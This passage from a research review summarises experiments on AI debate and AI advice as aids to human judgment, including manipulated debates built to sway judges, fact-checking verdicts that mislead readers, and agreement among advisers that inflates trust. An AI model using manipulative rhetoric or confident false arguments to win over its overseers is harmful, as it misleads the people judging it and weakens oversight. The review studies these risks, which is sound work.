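These judges were right about half the time in the manipulated debates. They did no better without manipulation, when 37 of 72 were right, so rhetoric does not explain why they did so poorly overall.

These judges did much better when the true side spoke first, and the gap was even wider in debates without manipulation, where accuracy was 75% when the true side spoke first and 32% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but the true side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the gap could also have arisen because the first two were easier. Among judges who explained their choice, accuracy ranged from 29% in the hardest story to 72% in the easiest. Presenting each story in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did with each of their debates, would separate the effect of order from that of difficulty.

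### Why the results differ

The most confident judges were right about three quarters of the time in one experiment and less than half the time in another. The difference probably has more to do with the questions than with the judges. Liu and colleagues paired the culprit with the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had most often thought guilty. People tend to be confident when an answer looks obvious, so a good false lead tends to make them confident in the wrong answer.

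If confident judges are right 80% of the time on straightforward stories and 20% of the time on deceptive ones, then with equal numbers of each they will be right half the time overall, and their confidence will appear worthless. With only four stories, one deceptive story can change the result considerably. Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, so a single misleading pair would affect their result less, although they too made the false statements plausible.

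Judges' earlier beliefs also differed. Judges had no opinion about a fictional porter before the debate, while the COVID-19 judges had held theirs for years. In the design by Carro and colleagues, about half of the judges held a false view of the topic, and they had the most room to improve. Their accuracy rose by 24 points, from 20% to 44%, compared with 9 points for people who started with the true view. Neither change was significant on its own. A sample with fewer mistaken people would probably have improved less, so the average gain of 16 points depends partly on whom the researchers recruited.

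The 8.6-point shift came from debates selected for their effect on AI judges. Liu and colleagues tested each manipulated debate on six AI models and kept it only if at least one model moved toward the manipulative side and none moved away; otherwise they generated it again. The result therefore shows that people can be vulnerable to rhetoric that has already worked on an AI judge, but not how much ordinary AI debaters would sway them. The researchers also told the systems which techniques to use, though debaters trained to win could well find such rhetoric themselves, since training would select for whatever persuades the judge.

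The adviser in consultancy argues for the wrong answer half the time, so outperforming consultancy does not show that debate is better than an ordinary AI system trying to give the right answer. Liu and colleagues had no group without debate, so their experiment cannot show whether debate helped or harmed the judges. The judges were right about half the time, but people who had read only a neutral summary of each case might have done better or worse.

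Hiding the text from judges does not by itself explain why the results differ. The detective-story judges and those in Khan and colleagues' study all relied on debaters for information about a text they could not see, but the detective-story judges did far worse. Both sides in the detective-story debates could follow their instructions to stick to the facts and still tell a plausible story, because the question was how to interpret the clues.

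### AI systems as judges

Carro and colleagues also had AI models judge the debates. The drop in confidence they report comes from these models, while human confidence rose on average in all of their experiments. To imitate people with different views, the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either the true or the false general belief about each topic. Its average confidence fell from 85 to 81 after debate and from 85 to 79 after consultancy.

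The lower confidence had little to do with whether the model was right. After debate, the model was right 93% of the time when given the true belief and 8% of the time when given the false one, but its average confidence was similar, at 82 and 80. Debate also tended to push the model further toward the belief it had been given. Accuracy rose by 2 points with the true belief and fell by 5 with the false one, though neither change was significant. When the question after the debate was about a different statement on the same topic, accuracy rose by 8 points and fell by 9, and both changes were significant.

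These results may partly reflect how the model handled conflicting instructions. The researchers told it to answer from its assigned perspective, but also to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. Without an assigned belief, the same model's accuracy fell from 85% to 79% after debate, while its confidence fell by only about 1 point. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, improved from 85% to 90%. Three other commercial models showed no significant change in accuracy, and their confidence barely changed. Accuracy fell in all three small open models tested, including a drop from 72% to 48% in Gemma-3-4B.

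Some AI judges have done better. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the demographic profiles and COVID-19 beliefs of their human judges, and let the debaters see these profiles. The model was right in 78.5% of debates with a profile and 69.8% without one, while the people it was imitating were right in 70.1%. An assigned belief therefore does not always prevent a model from judging correctly, although Carro and colleagues gave theirs a false belief directly about the topic of the debate.

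Letting AI judges talk to each other could make them less accurate. When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Judges in the minority often gave in. In panels without a consensus requirement, judges with the true belief had been slightly more confident than those with the false belief, but they abandoned a right answer 26% of the time, while those with the false belief adopted one 18% of the time. That difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the hope that a better-informed minority will persuade the others. Panels of seven that mixed different models did improve through discussion, from 58% to 64%. Their members were also assigned different personas, so the benefit may not have come from the mix of models.

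### The debaters' own confidence

A debater's apparent confidence may be a poor guide for judges who cannot follow the arguments. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten language models argue over six policy motions in 60 debates. After each of three speeches, the models privately rated their chances of winning from 0 to 100. Only one side can win, so the two sides' ratings should average 50. They averaged 73 after the opening speeches, which the models wrote before seeing their opponent's case, and 83 after the closing speeches. In 62% of the debates, both sides finished at 75 or higher.

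When Prasad and Nguyen made models debate copies of themselves, the models' average rating of their own chance of winning still rose from 64 to 75. Having a stronger model than the opponent therefore cannot explain the rise. When they also told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average started at 50 and rose to 57. When each side saw the other's ratings, the average still rose from 64 to 74. Human debaters can be overconfident too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study of college debaters who put their chances at 65% on average, but those ratings varied much more from person to person than the models' ratings varied from one another.

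These ratings measure expected success in a debate about policy, so a model could give itself a high rating without believing that its position is true. The models are also older than the best current ones. The ratings were private in most of the experiments, and Prasad and Nguyen did not test how people would react to them. If debaters do express this confidence in their speeches, both will seem about 83% sure of winning, and their confidence will give the judge no reason to prefer either one.

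In consultancy, the judge hears from only one AI system, and it sounds confident. This may be one reason consultancy made people more confident than debate did in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, but they did not vary how confident the systems sounded. A direct test would use the same arguments, change only how much confidence the systems express, and ask judges how confident they are before and after seeing the arguments.

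## Experiments in which people read AI arguments together with a verdict

In the experiments described so far, the judge decided which debater was right. Systems meant for the public often decide this themselves and show the debate to explain the result. A reader may then agree because the arguments are good or because the system gave an answer, and few experiments separate the two.

### How ED2D reaches a verdict

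Han, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, built a system called ED2D that classifies news claims as real or fake and explains its classification to readers. All of its agents run on GPT-4o. It works as follows:

1. The system sets up two teams of four agents, with areas of expertise that suit the claim. One team must argue that the claim is true and the other that it is fake.
2. The teams make opening statements and rebut each other.
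3. During a free debate, the system picks out up to five names or concepts from the claim, searches Wikipedia for them, and labels each passage it finds as supporting, refuting or neutral. The debaters use the supporting and refuting passages, and the neutral ones remain available to the judges.
4. The teams make closing statements.
5. A panel of AI judges scores both teams on factuality, reliability of sources, quality of reasoning, clarity and ethical considerations. On each criterion the two teams' scores must add up to seven, which rules out a tie.
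6. The system gives a verdict of "real" or "fake" and a summary of the main arguments, rebuttals and points of controversy.

If judges give whole-number scores, one could favor a team by a single point, such as 18 to 17, and the verdict would look the same as after a one-sided debate.

Han and colleagues tested ED2D on 448 claims that the fact-checking website Snopes had assessed in the first half of 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ends. ED2D was right about 77.9% of them, compared with 69.4% for GPT-4o when it just read retrieved evidence and answered. ED2D accepted 49 of the 252 false claims and rejected 50 of the 196 true ones, so its users would see a wrong verdict on more than one claim in five.

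### What right and wrong verdicts did to readers

Han and colleagues then recruited 200 people. Half saw only claims that ED2D had classified correctly, and half saw only claims it had misclassified. Each half contained four groups of 25. The control group read only the claims. Of the other three groups, one also read ED2D's verdict with the full transcript and evidence, one also read the Snopes article, and one read both. Everyone judged ten true and ten false claims. The researchers told participants that some explanations might be AI-generated and unreliable, and paid a bonus for accuracy.

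The share of right answers in each group was as follows:

| ED2D's verdict | Claims | Control | ED2D | Snopes | ED2D and Snopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | False | 63.6% | 80.4% | 85.6% | 88.0% |
| Right | True | 67.4% | 81.2% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| Wrong | False | 59.6% | 42.0% | 81.2% | 68.0% |
| Wrong | True | 68.8% | 52.0% | 82.8% | 75.6% |

ED2D's transcripts moved readers toward its verdict about as much when the verdict was wrong as when it was right. Averaged over true and false claims, readers gave the same answer as ED2D 81% of the time when it was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong. In the control group, who never saw a verdict, answers matched ED2D's 66% and 36% of the time, so the transcripts raised agreement by 15 points when ED2D was right and 17 points when it was wrong. Readers agreed less often with the wrong verdicts, seemingly because of what they already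 knew.

The two shifts come from different people and different claims, so their similarity may be partly luck. The experiment also makes ED2D's advice look worse than it is, because the people who saw wrong verdicts saw only wrong ones, 20 in a row. If the results carried over to all 448 claims, readers would be right about 73% of the time with ED2D and 65% without it. Someone who accepted every verdict would be right 78% of the time.

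Participants also rated each claim from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). When ED2D wrongly called true claims fake, the average rating was 2.95, compared with 4.28 in the control group. When it wrongly called false claims real, the average was 4.44, compared with 3.80. These averages show which way belief moved but are a poor measure of confidence. The average for a false claim rises by the same amount whether a reader moves from 1 to 4, becoming less sure the claim is false, or from 4 to 7, becoming certain it is true.

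People who read a wrong ED2D verdict together with the correct, human-written Snopes article judged claims correctly more often than the control group, but less often than people who read the Snopes article alone. The wrong verdict lowered accuracy by 13 points on false claims and 7 points on true ones.

After the main task, some of the people who had seen only correctly classified claims judged ten new claims without help. Those who had read ED2D's explanations were right 75.9% of the time, against 66.9% in the control group, so reading sound debates may help people learn to spot false claims. Han and colleagues did not run this test after wrong verdicts, from which readers might pick up bad habits just as easily.

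### Whether the debate caused the harm

The harm cannot be attributed to the debate format, because no group in this experiment read an explanation from a single AI system. No group read only the verdict or only the debate, either. A reader misled by ED2D may have found the winning team's arguments convincing, or may have read only the word "fake".

An older experiment found similar harm when people read a single AI explanation instead of a debate. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people to check claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. One group read a short explanation by GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, which said whether the claim was true. When the explanation was right, readers judged the claim correctly 87% of the time, compared with 61% for people who had no help. When it was wrong, they did so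 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people without help. This 14-point loss is close to the 17-point loss in the ED2D experiment. But the two experiments used different models and claims, and each group in the older one had only 16 people, so comparing them cannot show which format is more dangerous.

Another group read passages from Wikipedia instead. Overall, they were about as accurate as the people who read the AI explanation (73% and 74%). On claims where the AI explanation was wrong, the Wikipedia readers did much better, with 54% accuracy. But they took two and a half minutes per claim instead of one.

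### Arguments for both sides without a verdict

Si and colleagues also tried removing the verdict. They showed people two GPT-3.5 explanations for each claim, one of why it was true and another of why it was false. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims where the single explanation had been wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% where it had been right.

Whether showing both sides helps overall depends on how often the AI system is right. It raised readers' accuracy by 21 points when the single explanation was wrong and lowered it by 14 when the single explanation was right, so the two effects balance if the system is right 60% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right about 78% of these claims, so readers would have done better on average with the single explanation.

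Readers often had no good way to choose between the two explanations. In 42% of the reasons they gave, they compared how strong the explanations seemed. One false claim was that Joe Torre, a baseball manager, ranked third in history for wins. Some readers believed the made-up evidence in the explanation for the claim, even though the explanation against it correctly ranked him fifth. In another 27% of the reasons, readers noticed that both explanations supported the same answer. GPT-3.5 sometimes revealed the right answer this way when it had to defend a falsehood, but a system trained to win debates would probably learn not to.

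Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether their answers were right. Si and colleagues measured confidence on a five-point scale, converted to run from 0 to 1, and participants who had some form of help averaged above 0.6 even on their wrong answers. Those who read AI explanations, whether for one side or both, were less confident than those who read Wikipedia passages.

In a preliminary experiment reported in *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, with the help of a GPT-3.5 model. Half first read the model's arguments for each of the two possible answers. Everyone then talked to the model freely and gave a final answer. Those who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, a difference that was not significant. The model alone was right 75% of the time.

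*Confirmation bias* (2025), the extended version of the paper, reports that reading both arguments made people less inclined to follow the model. The odds they gave to its answer roughly tripled during the exchange, compared with a fivefold rise among people who had not read the arguments. In an exploratory analysis, those who had read the arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong, but their Brier scores were worse (0.376 compared with 0.329). Recchia and colleagues attribute this to the model's high accuracy. If an adviser is right three quarters of the time, a person who trusts it more will usually score better, even if they check nothing.

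Each of the 192 participants got one question that the model had answered wrongly beforehand, and 72 of them still ended up with the right answer. In 20 of these conversations, the model changed its answer and argued for the right one. In 40 others, the participant drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer from several replies. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a model that lies competently or is consistently mistaken.

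These one-turn arguments are a weak test of debate because they lack the rebuttals that debaters exchanged in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. The model was also wrong only a quarter of the time, so its accuracy was harder to beat than that of the adviser in consultancy.

Reading an AI debate about a political or social controversy may not change people's beliefs. In *Argumentative Experience*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared a system in which several AI personas debate a controversial topic with a search system that retrieves material for two opposing positions. They tracked participants' eye movements and measured their beliefs before and after. According to their 2025 reanalysis, the debates did not significantly increase attention to opposing views or move people away from their earlier beliefs. The debates did offer some protection against biases linked to individual ways of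 thinking. Since such topics often have no agreed answer, the experiment cannot show whether participants were wrong to keep their beliefs.

### Researching an answer after seeing it

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues had people read an AI system's verdict and then check it. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions in the same subjects. For each question, participants first estimated the probability of the two answers. They then saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave a second estimate. They gave a third after about 20 minutes of online research without generative AI. Half of them also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to test its answer.

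The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, which supports the milder claim about confidence but not the strict one. People's final accuracy was 74%, or 73% with the list of questions, compared with 75% for GPT-4 itself. The list made people less willing to accept right answers without making them more skeptical of wrong ones.

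Participants' explanations suggest how this happened. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI was correct. But finding no contradiction is weak evidence that an answer is right if the search would probably have missed a mistake anyway, and the same is true of an opponent's silence in a debate. Suppose a search turns up a contradiction for one in five wrong answers and never for a right one. If the adviser is right 75% of the time, finding nothing should raise confidence in its answer only from 75% to 79%. The searches in this experiment were probably weak, since the subjects were specialized and experts thought that only 39% of GPT-4's suggested questions would lead a layperson toward the right answer.

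People who weigh evidence correctly should, on average, become less sure of a false answer as they research it. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes. Participants may have counted support for any part of GPT-4's explanation as support for its conclusion. Alternatively, the available sources may have been misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, since there were only 12 of them out of 48. The experiment didn't include a debate, but the same thing could happen to a debate judge who knows or can guess which side the more capable system favors.

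### Whether people learn when an assistant is wrong

People who cannot tell that an explanation is wrong might still learn from experience which systems deserve trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using conversations about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer always, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer.

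In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. The assistant that had always been right won the fifth conversation 95% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong still won 61%. Across all groups, confidence on the fifth question rose from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. Jones and colleagues treat a confidence of zero as a pure guess, so these ratings mean that students put their chance of being right at 60% and then 88%. They had chosen the question each student was least sure of, which left a lot of room for confidence to rise. Accuracy could hardly have improved, because the assistant argued for the wrong answer about half the time and was equally persuasive either way.

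When another 128 students took part without learning the right answers, the assistant's record made no difference. The assistant that had always been right won the fifth conversation 90% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong won 89%. The students rated the always-wrong assistant as mistaken more often, but their reliance on it did not change.

Jones and colleagues confirmed this in a third experiment, which randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. This time, on the fifth question, the assistant tried to talk each student out of the correct answer they were most confident in. With feedback, it succeeded 67% of the time if it had always been right before and 21% if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which did not differ significantly.

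Some students in the third experiment saw only a single message stating which answer was correct, with no argument. These messages changed people's answers 17% of the time, compared with 42% for conversations, so arguments added a good deal to the effect of announcing an answer. This makes it more likely that the ED2D transcripts also added to the effect of the verdicts, although reading a transcript is less engaging than having a conversation.

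The experiments give mixed evidence on whether the truth is easier to argue for. On questions that students were unsure about, the assistant was no more persuasive when it was right. A fourth experiment used questions on which people were confident and gave them feedback after each conversation. GPT-5 won the final conversation 78% of the time when arguing for the truth and 63% when arguing for a falsehood, a difference just short of significance. Human advisers were less persuasive but showed a larger gap, at 65% and 33%. People may need some knowledge of a subject before true arguments persuade them more than false ones. Nobody rebutted the assistant, so these results do not test Irving and colleagues' claim that lies are easy to refute.

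### What users say about visible reasoning

Readers rarely learn afterwards whether a verdict was right, so designers hope that showing how several AI agents reached it will help people decide how far to trust it. Pareek, Govers and Kollerup had people try five interfaces that revealed the workings of a multi-agent system in different ways, on information-seeking and logical reasoning tasks. How much detail suited participants depended on the task, their expertise and how much they tended to trust AI, and they weighed the benefit of seeing more against the effort of reading it.

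In interviews for *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), some early adopters who build multi-agent systems wanted visual displays of how agents communicate. One said the interactions between agents are important for working out why something happened. Another valued step-by-step records that let users "jump into different areas of the conversation and pinpoint areas" of interest.

Both studies examined what people want and how they interpret what they see, but did not measure whether they catch more errors. A builder usually searches a record because something has visibly gone wrong. The people who read ED2D's wrong verdicts also had the full transcript, but they had no sign that there was a mistake to look for.

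## Experiments in which several AI advisers agree or disagree

People can see AI systems disagree without a debate, for example by putting one question to two chatbots or using a tool that displays several models' answers side by side. They learn what each system concluded, and perhaps why, but the systems don't respond to each other. Experiments with separate advisers are therefore a less direct guide to AI debate than experiments with judges, but they let researchers observe how agreement affects people apart from any exchange of arguments.

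### Agreement that carries no information

The cleanest test is the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, in which the AI system was right equally often whether its assessments of the photographs and the specifications agreed or conflicted. The participants, who had all bought or assessed used cars before, each looked at 16 listings from a German website and decided whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had determined the right answers. GPT-5.1 assessed the photographs and the specifications separately, then assessed everything together and gave its overall advice. Every participant saw this advice, and half also saw the two separate assessments.

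Participants who saw the partial assessments accepted right advice 74.7% of the time, compared with 69.8% for the others, and rejected wrong advice 35.8% of the time, compared with 41.9%. The effect came from the cars on which the assessments agreed:

| Partial assessments | Visible to participants | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | No | 70.8% | 37.5% |
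| Agreed | Yes | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Conflicted | No | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Conflicted | Yes | 69.4% | 46.7% |

Seeing the advisers agree raised participants' acceptance of right advice by about 9 percentage points and of wrong advice by 12.5. Participants still made slightly better decisions about these cars, because the advice was right three times as often as it was wrong. For every 100 such cars, they made about seven more right decisions when the advice was right and three fewer when it was wrong. The same shifts would have lowered their accuracy if the advice had been right less than about 58% of the time.

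Across all the cars, accuracy rose by only 2.2 points, which was not significant. Some participants also read short explanations of the advice. Those who saw both the explanations and the partial assessments did best, getting 66.9% of their decisions right, but they would have got 75% right by accepting all the advice. Agreement therefore pushed people in a useful direction here, but not by helping them recognize which advice was good.

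Visible conflict changed almost nothing. Ignoring it was the right response in this experiment, since conflict was no more informative than agreement, but participants could not have known that because nobody told them what a conflict meant or gave them the right answers as they went along. The display may also have made conflicts look less serious. There were only two possible verdicts, so the overall advice always matched one of the two conflicting assessments. Participants therefore saw two verdicts against one and may have taken this as a majority.

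The results for wrong advice come from only eight cars with agreeing assessments and eight with conflicting ones. Even when the assessments were hidden, participants rejected wrong advice less often for the cars with agreeing assessments, so those errors may have been harder to spot. That would not explain why participants rejected wrong advice even less often when they were shown the agreement, because that comparison is between people who judged cars from the same set.

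Participants also rated their confidence and their trust in the system, but Mishra and colleagues did not report these ratings. Their experiment shows that uninformative agreement can increase reliance, but not whether it also makes people more confident in their answers.

### Panels of three or five advisers

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) measured how advice from a panel affected people's confidence in their predictions. Each of the 348 participants made 50 predictions about one of three questions: whether an American had earned more than $50,000 a year in the 1990s, whether a defendant would commit another offense within two years, or whether someone would want to meet a speed-dating partner again. Participants answered before and after reading the advice, rating their confidence from 0 to 6 each time.

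In the main study, 260 of these people received advice from one, three or five AI advisers. The advisers were decision trees, which are simple models that make predictions through a series of yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o put their reasons into ordinary language. Each tree was right in 35 of the 50 cases, or 70%. Participants' first answers were right 64% of the time.

With three advisers, confidence rose after unanimous advice and fell after split advice in every task. The last two columns below cover the cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the majority's:

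| Task | Three advisers | Confidence before and after | Switched to a right majority | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 3.90 to 4.41 | 90% | 21% |
| Income | Split | 3.47 to 3.26 | 46% | 60% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 3.66 to 4.06 | 54% | 42% |
| Reoffending | Split | 3.69 to 3.46 | 31% | 75% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 3.86 to 4.26 | 59% | 32% |
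| Dating | Split | 3.58 to 3.36 | 37% | 65% |

Part of the rise in confidence was warranted, because agreement among the advisers was evidence that their answer was right. Three independent advisers with this accuracy would be right 93% of the time when unanimous, while the majority would be right 70% of the time when they split. These trees had learned from the same 500 cases, so their agreement was probably weaker evidence than these figures suggest. But Tsuchiya and Baba found that unanimous panels were more accurate than the participants, who therefore had good reason to feel surer when a panel agreed.

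The unanimous cases may also have been easier. In the income task, participants were already more confident about these cases before they read any advice. Unlike Mishra and colleagues with their car assessments, Tsuchiya and Baba did not control how often the panels agreed, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of seeing agreement from the effect of an easier case.

Changes in confidence did not always match changes in accuracy. After split advice from three advisers, participants became less confident in all three tasks, but their answers became significantly more accurate. After unanimous advice in the income task, they became more confident but not significantly more accurate, probably because most of their first answers to these cases were already right. In the other two tasks, unanimous advice raised both confidence and accuracy.

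Lower confidence after a split could still have been sensible, since disagreement that arises on its own can be a sign of a hard question. The ratings were not probabilities, so they cannot show whether participants were too sure or not sure enough. The averages also combine right and wrong answers, so they do not show how confident people became when a unanimous panel misled them.

The switching rates are more worrying, because they give no sign that people could tell when a unanimous panel was mistaken. In the income task, participants contradicted by a unanimous panel switched from a wrong answer 90% of the time and from a right one 79% of the time. In the other two tasks, they switched from right answers slightly more often than from wrong ones (58% and 54% for reoffending, 68% and 59% for dating). The figures for right answers probably come from few cases, since unanimous panels were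 seldom wrong.

Some participants treated agreement as evidence, and one wrote that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it." Others described something closer to social pressure. One felt obliged to go along once the panel had formed a majority, and another felt pressured by the repetition of similar opinions. Both reactions lead to the same visible change of answer, but only the first involves a judgment about which answer is right.

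These effects did not increase steadily with the number of advisers. In the income and dating tasks, three advisers made people 3 to 4 points more accurate than one did, while five brought no significant improvement over one. Confidence rose after the advice in most groups, regardless of panel size. In a second study, Tsuchiya and Baba gave three advisers names, photographs of faces and a conversational tone, and found no significant effect on accuracy or reliance.

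### Second opinions that contradict the first

A second opinion can also make people less willing to follow an AI system. In the first of three experiments in *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024), 428 people decided whether each of 20 movie reviews was positive or negative. An AI model advised all of them and was right about 15 of the reviews. Most participants saw a second opinion on each review from another crowd worker. These opinions matched the AI's advice about 77%, 51% or 30% of the time, depending on the group.

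People who saw second opinions accepted less of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong, and their overall accuracy did not change significantly. The effect was larger when the second opinions disagreed more often. According to the researchers' statistical model, a typical participant with no second opinion accepted right advice about 87% of the time and wrong advice about 79% of the time. When a second opinion contradicted the AI, these rates fell to between 67% and 73% for right advice and between 49% and 59% for wrong advice. A second opinion that agreed with the AI did not make people more willing to follow the AI's advice.

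This is nearly the reverse of the used-car result, where agreement increased reliance and conflict had no effect. The difference may arise because a contradicting second opinion left participants with one verdict on each side, while a conflict between the car assessments still left two verdicts against one. The source of the second opinion may also matter, since a person judging a movie review is more clearly a separate adviser than another part of the same AI system is.

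Lu and colleagues ran a second experiment with 516 people to test whether the source of the second opinions mattered. They used the same crowd workers' opinions but told some participants that the opinions came from another AI model. The label did not significantly change how much people relied on the AI's advice. Second opinions again led people to reject correct advice more often, and two of the four groups that saw them were significantly less accurate than people who saw none. Because no second AI model took part, the experiment tested how people respond when they believe that two AI systems disagree, but not the effect of errors that two real systems would share.

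The first experiment's results for confidence are more encouraging. People whose second opinions usually contradicted the AI were more confident in their right decisions than people who saw no second opinion, while confidence in wrong decisions did not differ significantly. This suggests that disagreement does not simply raise or lower people's confidence regardless of whether they are right.

Participants in this group also spent longer on each task, so they may have settled some disagreements by rereading the movie review, which contains the evidence. Disagreements about whether a defendant will reoffend are much harder to settle this way, which might be why split panels lowered confidence in the experiment by Tsuchiya and Baba.

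Lu and colleagues then let 336 people choose when to see a second opinion. Overall, people with this option accepted less wrong advice but rejected more right advice, as before. In one condition, where the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI, those who asked for them accepted less wrong advice than similar people without the option, and did not reject more right advice. People may sometimes sense when advice needs checking, but this result comes from a subgroup that selected itself.

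### Disagreements that people can check

A contradiction is more useful when it also shows which statement is wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer hard factual questions with help from an AI system whose answers were wrong half the time. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, one answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million.

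Participants accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. A reader who noticed the Brazilian figures could work out that the true share was about half without knowing anything about South America. Participants who saw two opposing verdicts on a used car had no comparable way to tell which was right.

This is only a partial exception to the finding that people respond to disagreement without regard to who is right. There were only three contradictions, and Kim and colleagues did not assign them at random, so the questions themselves may explain part of the difference. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so people might have rejected right answers just as readily if they had found one.

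Kim and colleagues did assign links to sources at random, so the links give stronger evidence that checking helps. When the system offered no explanation, adding links raised acceptance of right answers from 67% to 73% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones from 78% to 68%. The links led to real and mostly accurate pages, and 45 participants wrote that they had rejected the system's answer when a source contradicted it. Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a link.

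Even this useful form of disagreement did not keep confidence in line with accuracy. When the system answered wrongly, links raised participants' average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, although only 32% of them reached the right answer. Confidence rose more when the system was right, from 4.55 to 5.50.

Explanations also raised confidence in both cases. Without links, adding an explanation to the bare answer raised people's confidence by 0.71 points when the answer was right and 0.55 points when it was wrong. Explaining a wrong answer also reduced the share of people who reached the right answer from 22% to 17%. These results come closest to the strict worry about confidence, but they involve a single adviser and no visible disagreement.

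### Lone dissenters and growing majorities

One dissenting adviser can make people less likely to follow the majority, though it does not necessarily improve their decisions. In Tsuchiya and Baba's reoffending task, participants switched from their first answer 67% of the time when all five advisers contradicted it, and 38% of the time when one of the five dissented from the majority. In the dating task, the rate fell from 65% to 42%. With one dissenter, participants' confidence no longer rose significantly after the advice. It fell significantly only when the panel split three to two, and only in the income and reoffending tasks.

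In the reoffending task, participants who had initially disagreed with the panel were right less often after four-to-one advice (37% of the time) than after unanimous advice (67%). A lone dissenter did not significantly help people keep a right answer when the majority was wrong in any of the three tasks. Each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a real benefit.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, looked at how such effects develop over a conversation. Their 127 participants discussed one factual claim and one question of values with three GPT-4o agents in a group chat. After each of four rounds, they rated their opinion and their confidence. The researchers scripted the agents' positions in one of three ways:

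- All three agents opposed the participant throughout.
- One agent opposed the participant while two gave support.
- One agent opposed the participant at first, then the two supporters changed sides, one in the third round and the other in the fourth.

On the factual claims, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all three agents opposed them. By the middle of the conversation, their confidence had also risen more than that of people who faced a single opponent. When the agents changed sides one by one, confidence rose later, but by the last round it had also risen more than with a single opponent. The agents were scripted to change sides, so their growing agreement was not evidence that the opposing argument was strong, but people may have taken it as a sign that the argument was persuading the other agents.

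Confidence generally rose during these conversations. Using a model, the researchers estimated an average rise of about 15 points out of 100 for factual claims and 7 for questions of values across the three arrangements and four rounds. The experiment did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show how much of the rise was warranted. The results suggest that confidence responds to the pattern of agreement as well as to the arguments, although the content of the agents' messages could also have differed between the arrangements.

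The participants' comments show that agreement among the agents can make people resist their view. When the agents sounded repetitive or scripted, some people suspected coordinated pressure and held to their original view more firmly. Others dismissed the two supportive agents as "yes-men" and took the dissenter more seriously because it seemed independent. Some people also became suspicious when agents changed sides without explanation. When average confidence rises, some people may therefore have become surer by accepting the agents' view and others by resisting it.

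People can also go along with AI agents without being satisfied with the result. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) studied groups of people and AI agents that had to settle on a shared description. When agents made up a large share of the group, people were most willing to adopt the agents' wording but least satisfied with what the group agreed on. How often people adopted the agents' wording was therefore not a reliable measure of their approval.

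### When an AI contradicts a doctor

Disagreement can also change what people think of the adviser. Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* describes an experiment in which 135 American adults had an online therapy session about everyday stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioral therapy, a common form of talk therapy. A second system, presented as the doctor's AI assistant, then agreed or disagreed.

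When the assistant agreed, participants found the doctor's assessment more credible. When it disagreed, they saw the medical situation as more uncertain and the doctor as lazier. Both effects occurred only among people who found Dr. Alex relatively human-like. Disagreement increased perceived uncertainty especially strongly among people who believed that machines are more accurate and objective than humans.

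These participants could not tell who was right, and the experiment had no correct answer to check them against. If an assistant sometimes catches a doctor's mistakes, its objection should make a patient less certain. Thinking the doctor lazy is harder to justify, because a doctor who asks for a second opinion has done more work than one who doesn't. The researchers suggest that doctors explain why the AI might disagree, for instance because its data came mostly from white Western patients. This would help the patient decide how much weight to give the disagreement.

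### What records of everyday use can add

In all of these experiments, researchers chose the questions and showed people the conflicting advice. Biswas and Lin used records of ordinary conversations to study how often people question an AI system without such prompting. They examined 368,644 replies to answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of these replies, the user asked for support or disputed the answer. These replies were concentrated in some conversations, so an average user may question answers less often than that figure suggests.

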